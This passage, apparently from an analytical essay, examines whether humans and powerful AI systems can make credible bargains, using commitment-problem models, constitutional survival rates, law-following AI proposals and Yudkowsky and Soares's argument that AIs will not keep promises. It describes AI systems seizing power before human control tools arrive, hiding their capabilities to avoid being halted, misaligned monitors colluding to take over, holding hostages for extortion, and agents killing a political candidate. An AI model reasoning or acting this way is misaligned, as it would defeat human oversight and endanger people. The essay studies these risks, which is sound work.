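The same arithmetic works against humans when they expect to recover. Suppose the AI would win 80 percent of the time today, but humans will finish new control tools within a year and cut its chance to 30 percent. The AI can lock in 6.4 now. Humans can credibly promise it only 4.96, because their later governments could force it down to 44 percent of each year's output. The AI would need 60 percent to be willing to wait, so humans need a device that makes later governments hand over another 16 percent of output every year. That stream is worth 1.6 at the moment of recovery, so G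 in the inequality G < C + P is at least 1.6.

Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* summarises work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which coups follow a similar pattern. The poor govern, and a recession gives the rich a chance to seize power. The poor would like to buy them off with low taxes, but everyone knows the poor will raise taxes once the economy recovers and the threat has passed, so the rich take over while they can. Political parties that expect to be out of office for a long time lock in rigid policies for the same reason, which fairly describes Fidesz's cardinal laws.

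Powell himself wonders whether power often shifts by as much as the inequality requires. A party that is losing power can spend more on arms. One that needs to pay more today can borrow or get foreign aid, but humanity as a whole has nobody to borrow from. An AI system that gets stronger whenever somebody installs more chips might also gain power faster than any state has.

### What leverage humans keep

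Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models how long humans can hold on to a good bargain as AI systems improve. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human cooperation. Let γ be the output that humans could destroy if bargaining failed, as a fraction of everything the AI could produce. Finally, let h be the share of all resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about humans will accept a deal that leaves them better off than that only if

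h < (1 − θ) + γ.

In some of Mohseni's examples, AI makes resources three times as productive as they are in human hands, so h is one third. An AI that needs humans for half its output could accept such a deal. One that can produce 80 percent alone would accept it only if humans could also destroy more than 13 percent of its potential output, and for one that doesn't need humans at all, the threshold is a third. Humans will find it harder to threaten losses that large as AI improves, because destroying a fixed amount matters less to a system that produces ten times as much. Horses had leverage only because people needed their work, and most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

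Humans may not get a good deal even where one is possible. An AI with enough bargaining power gives humans only enough to keep them working, which can be less than they had before. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but bargaining with an AI that did not care about humans produced one in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

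The model also includes a version of the power-shift problem. Humans can halt the move to stronger AI after a first period, and they do if they expect a worse bargain later. Some of these halts are wasteful, because both sides would have gained from continuing under terms that the AI could not credibly promise. In one example, wasteful halts occur in 65 percent of the possible later situations if the AI gives human welfare no weight. They occur in 86 percent if it gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1, because humans are then better off and have more to lose. They disappear only when the weight exceeds about 0.995.

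A device that bound the AI to its later terms would prevent every wasteful halt. Mohseni expects it to work best if humans build it while they can still stop the transition, since its terms will reflect each side's strength at the time of the agreement. The device also has to bind an AI that may one day outthink whoever enforces it.

Mohseni's device binds the AI. A device that binds humans has a more awkward timing problem. While the AI is weak, it has little to bargain with, so it cannot insist on good security for the humans' promises. By the time it is strong enough to insist, humans may have little that it wants.

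Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will need humans less as it improves, and accepts that an AI with modest aims might leave humans alone without any bargain. Humans may not know which stage they have reached. If they would halt any system they recognised as highly capable, such a system gains by hiding its ability, whatever its goals. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it and tests catch 60 percent of attempts to hide. Hiding then has an expected value of 40, so the system will hide whenever the burden of hiding is less than 40. In Powell's model, the parties fight even though each knows the other's strength. Uncertainty about that strength would give them further reasons to fight.

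### How yearly risks add up

An AI that accepts a promise while it is weak may have to rely on it for a long time, and small yearly risks compound. About half of all national constitutions are gone after 19 years. If the risk is constant, that means about 3.6 percent end each year and about 16 percent last 50 years (0.5^(50/19)).

| Yearly risk of a breach | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 500 years |
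|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3.6% | 69% | 16% | 3% | practically none |

Assuming a constant risk obscures large differences between countries. Suppose half of all constitutions face a risk of 1 percent a year and the other half 10 percent. About half would survive 19 years, but 31 percent would reach 50, nearly all of them from the safer group. An AI that could tell the two groups apart, partly from a constitution's age, would do much better than the average suggests.

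The constant rate also spreads the risk evenly over time, whereas wars, slumps and landslide elections concentrate it in particular years. The arrival of AI more capable than humans would be a bigger upheaval than most in the historical record, so historical rates may be far too low for the years that matter most. A promise can also end before the constitution does, as the one to India's princes did, or outlast it, as state debts usually do.

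How much an AI loses from a breach depends on the kind of promise. If the chance of a breach is 3.6 percent a year, an AI owed fifty yearly payments could expect to receive about 23 of them. A promise never to delete the AI is worth nothing to it after the first breach.

### No court above humanity

Lenders who distrusted Argentina could go to a court in New York. If every government on Earth jointly made a promise to an AI system, there would be no foreign court or outside guarantor to enforce it. Powell compares peace agreements with binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser has to comply, and nobody could make humanity comply.

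Rival states might watch one another for breaches, but their rivalry can also weaken humans' bargaining position. Mohseni shows that if several groups can each supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until none gets more than it would have had without a deal. A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the most advanced chips. The AI would want that group's promise most, and the group might trade away everyone else's interests.

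Since no outsider is available, the AI itself might have to hold the security. It could keep the only keys to the computers it runs on, which would raise C, or hold something that humans would hate to lose, which would raise P. Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) points out that the safest hostage is one that the giver values and the holder does not, because the holder has no wish to keep it. The only copy of the key to a country's encrypted land records would fit that description better than a warehouse of chips.

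But giving an AI security against a broken promise can also shift power. Powell notes that Fearon's commitment problems include cases where a concession strengthens the side that receives it, so that side can then demand more. An AI that could black out a city to punish a broken promise could also threaten a blackout to get a better deal. The security would have to be large enough to deter a breach but too small to use for extortion, and there may be no such amount.

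Humans and the AI could instead ask another AI to enforce the deal, but humans would first have to trust that AI's goals, as they would with any institution run by AI officials. Mohseni makes the same point about any law meant to protect humans after they have lost their leverage, because only another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself could enforce it.

### A more skilful counterparty

A very capable system might judge human promises better than investors do. It could read every budget, speech and court filing, and it would probably have noticed years in advance that the Federal Trade Commission's protection was weakening. Governments that mean to keep their word would therefore need less elaborate proof. This would not help them much with promises that last for decades, because even an excellent forecaster may be unable to predict elections thirty years ahead. A system that sees a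 breach is likely may also act before it happens.

An AI's superior skill does more damage inside the institutions that should bind both sides. In a court that hears disputes between humans and AI systems, a system that argues better than any lawyer may win cases it ought to lose, and an unscrupulous one might bribe or blackmail the judges. If AI systems came to control the court, it would punish every breach by humans, which would make human promises more reliable. But the AI systems' own promises would become worthless, and humans would have good reason to abolish the court while they still could.

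Humans would probably need AI systems to help watch other AI systems. Mohseni examines what happens if the monitors come from the population they watch. The model assumes that systems which keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned systems leave humans 20 percent of resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, but misaligned ones would lose 40 percent on average if the monitors were honest. Misaligned systems die out if they make up less than half of the population. Above half, too few honest monitors remain and the misaligned systems take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.

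### Officials who always obey

A government that wants to break its word needs people to freeze the account, seize the chips or unplug the machine. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the limits of that right are unclear. Every official who might refuse adds to C.

Suppose an order to break a promise has to pass through five officials, each with a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five obey is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace four of the officials, that chance rises to 80 percent.

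*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that serve their principals loyally and consider the law only to predict what the authorities might do. In one of its scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election campaign tells a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, without needing any human officer to agree.

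An article on the same idea in Lawfare, a legal publication, cites the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who called subordinates' fear of prosecution "a very powerful check" on the executive branch. AI agents have no innate fear of punishment, so that check would weaken as they replaced human subordinates.

O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law to require AI agents to be law-following, at least in some settings. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines this as refusing illegal orders and refusing to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The agents would have legal duties without becoming legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, regards this as the proposal's central innovation. It may suit an AI official, but it would not by itself give an AI counterparty any right to sue.

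Such agents, if developers could make them reliable, might guard a promise better than people do, because nobody could frighten them with dismissal. They would stop a minister from seizing an AI's assets without legal authority, but they would not stop parliament from repealing the promise. After a repeal, they would carry out the new law just as faithfully. Law-following officials in Budapest, for example, would have ended President Sulyok's term on schedule. And if thousands of the agents were copies of one model, a single error in its legal reasoning could make them all comply with an unlawful order, whereas human officials tend to disagree with one another.

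### Whether the AI would keep its side

A settlement also fails if humans cannot trust the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humans can't. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI that humans could still shut down. The AI asks humans to let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and offers them part of the universe's resources in return.

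Some writers expect a superintelligence to break its word because it would have neither honour nor any practical reason to keep a bargain. People evolved a dislike of cheating because they dealt with the same neighbours again and again. Training an AI is a different process and would be unlikely to produce the same instinct. Even human honour often fails when one side is much stronger, as when European settlers took land that they had left to Native Americans by treaty. A superintelligence would have no punishment to fear from humans, and so no reason to give them what it had promised.

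Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI could sincerely bind itself. It might badly want a deal, for instance because a reckless rival company is two months from releasing a superintelligence that would destroy both the AI and humanity. Humans still couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone offered a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should accept only if the chance that it runs is above 80 percent, but a clever salesman who notices that the buyer can't tell which cars run will offer the broken ones.

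The young AI also can't bind what it will become, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. It has the same problem as a government trying to bind later governments.

Yudkowsky and Soares still say that nobody should make a deal with an AI and then be the first to break it. They object to the false promises some users made to ChatGPT in 2024, when they offered it $2,000 they had no intention of paying because this sometimes produced more thorough answers.

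Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest where the AI must keep its side of the deal last, after it has escaped all human control. In the deals proposed for early schemers, the AI hands over its evidence first and humans pay later, so the main difficulty is whether humans will keep their promises. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, and that a deal could work if humans learned to predict what a young AI would turn into, though they think humans are far from being able to.

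Another reply is to split the exchange into small steps. Suppose that an AI and a company trade security research for computing time in a hundred instalments. Each side loses 1 by giving an instalment and gains 3 by receiving one. A side that takes an instalment without giving its own saves 1 but loses the net gain of 2 from every later exchange, so cheating leaves it worse off in every exchange before the last.

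If both sides know which exchange is the last, though, each expects the other to cheat in it. Neither then has a reason to be honest in the exchange before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. An uncertain ending solves this problem. In this example, each side does better by being honest as long as each exchange has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to another.

Small steps limit what either side can lose at once, so they suit trades in research or modest amounts of computing time, but not the bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which some step eventually frees the AI from any need for humans. The AI might well recognise that step before humans did, and it would then know that it had no further need to cooperate.

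Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could solve this problem between themselves. They could design a third system that both fully understood and gradually hand it power until it could enforce their deal. Humans could not take part on equal terms because they could not check the design.
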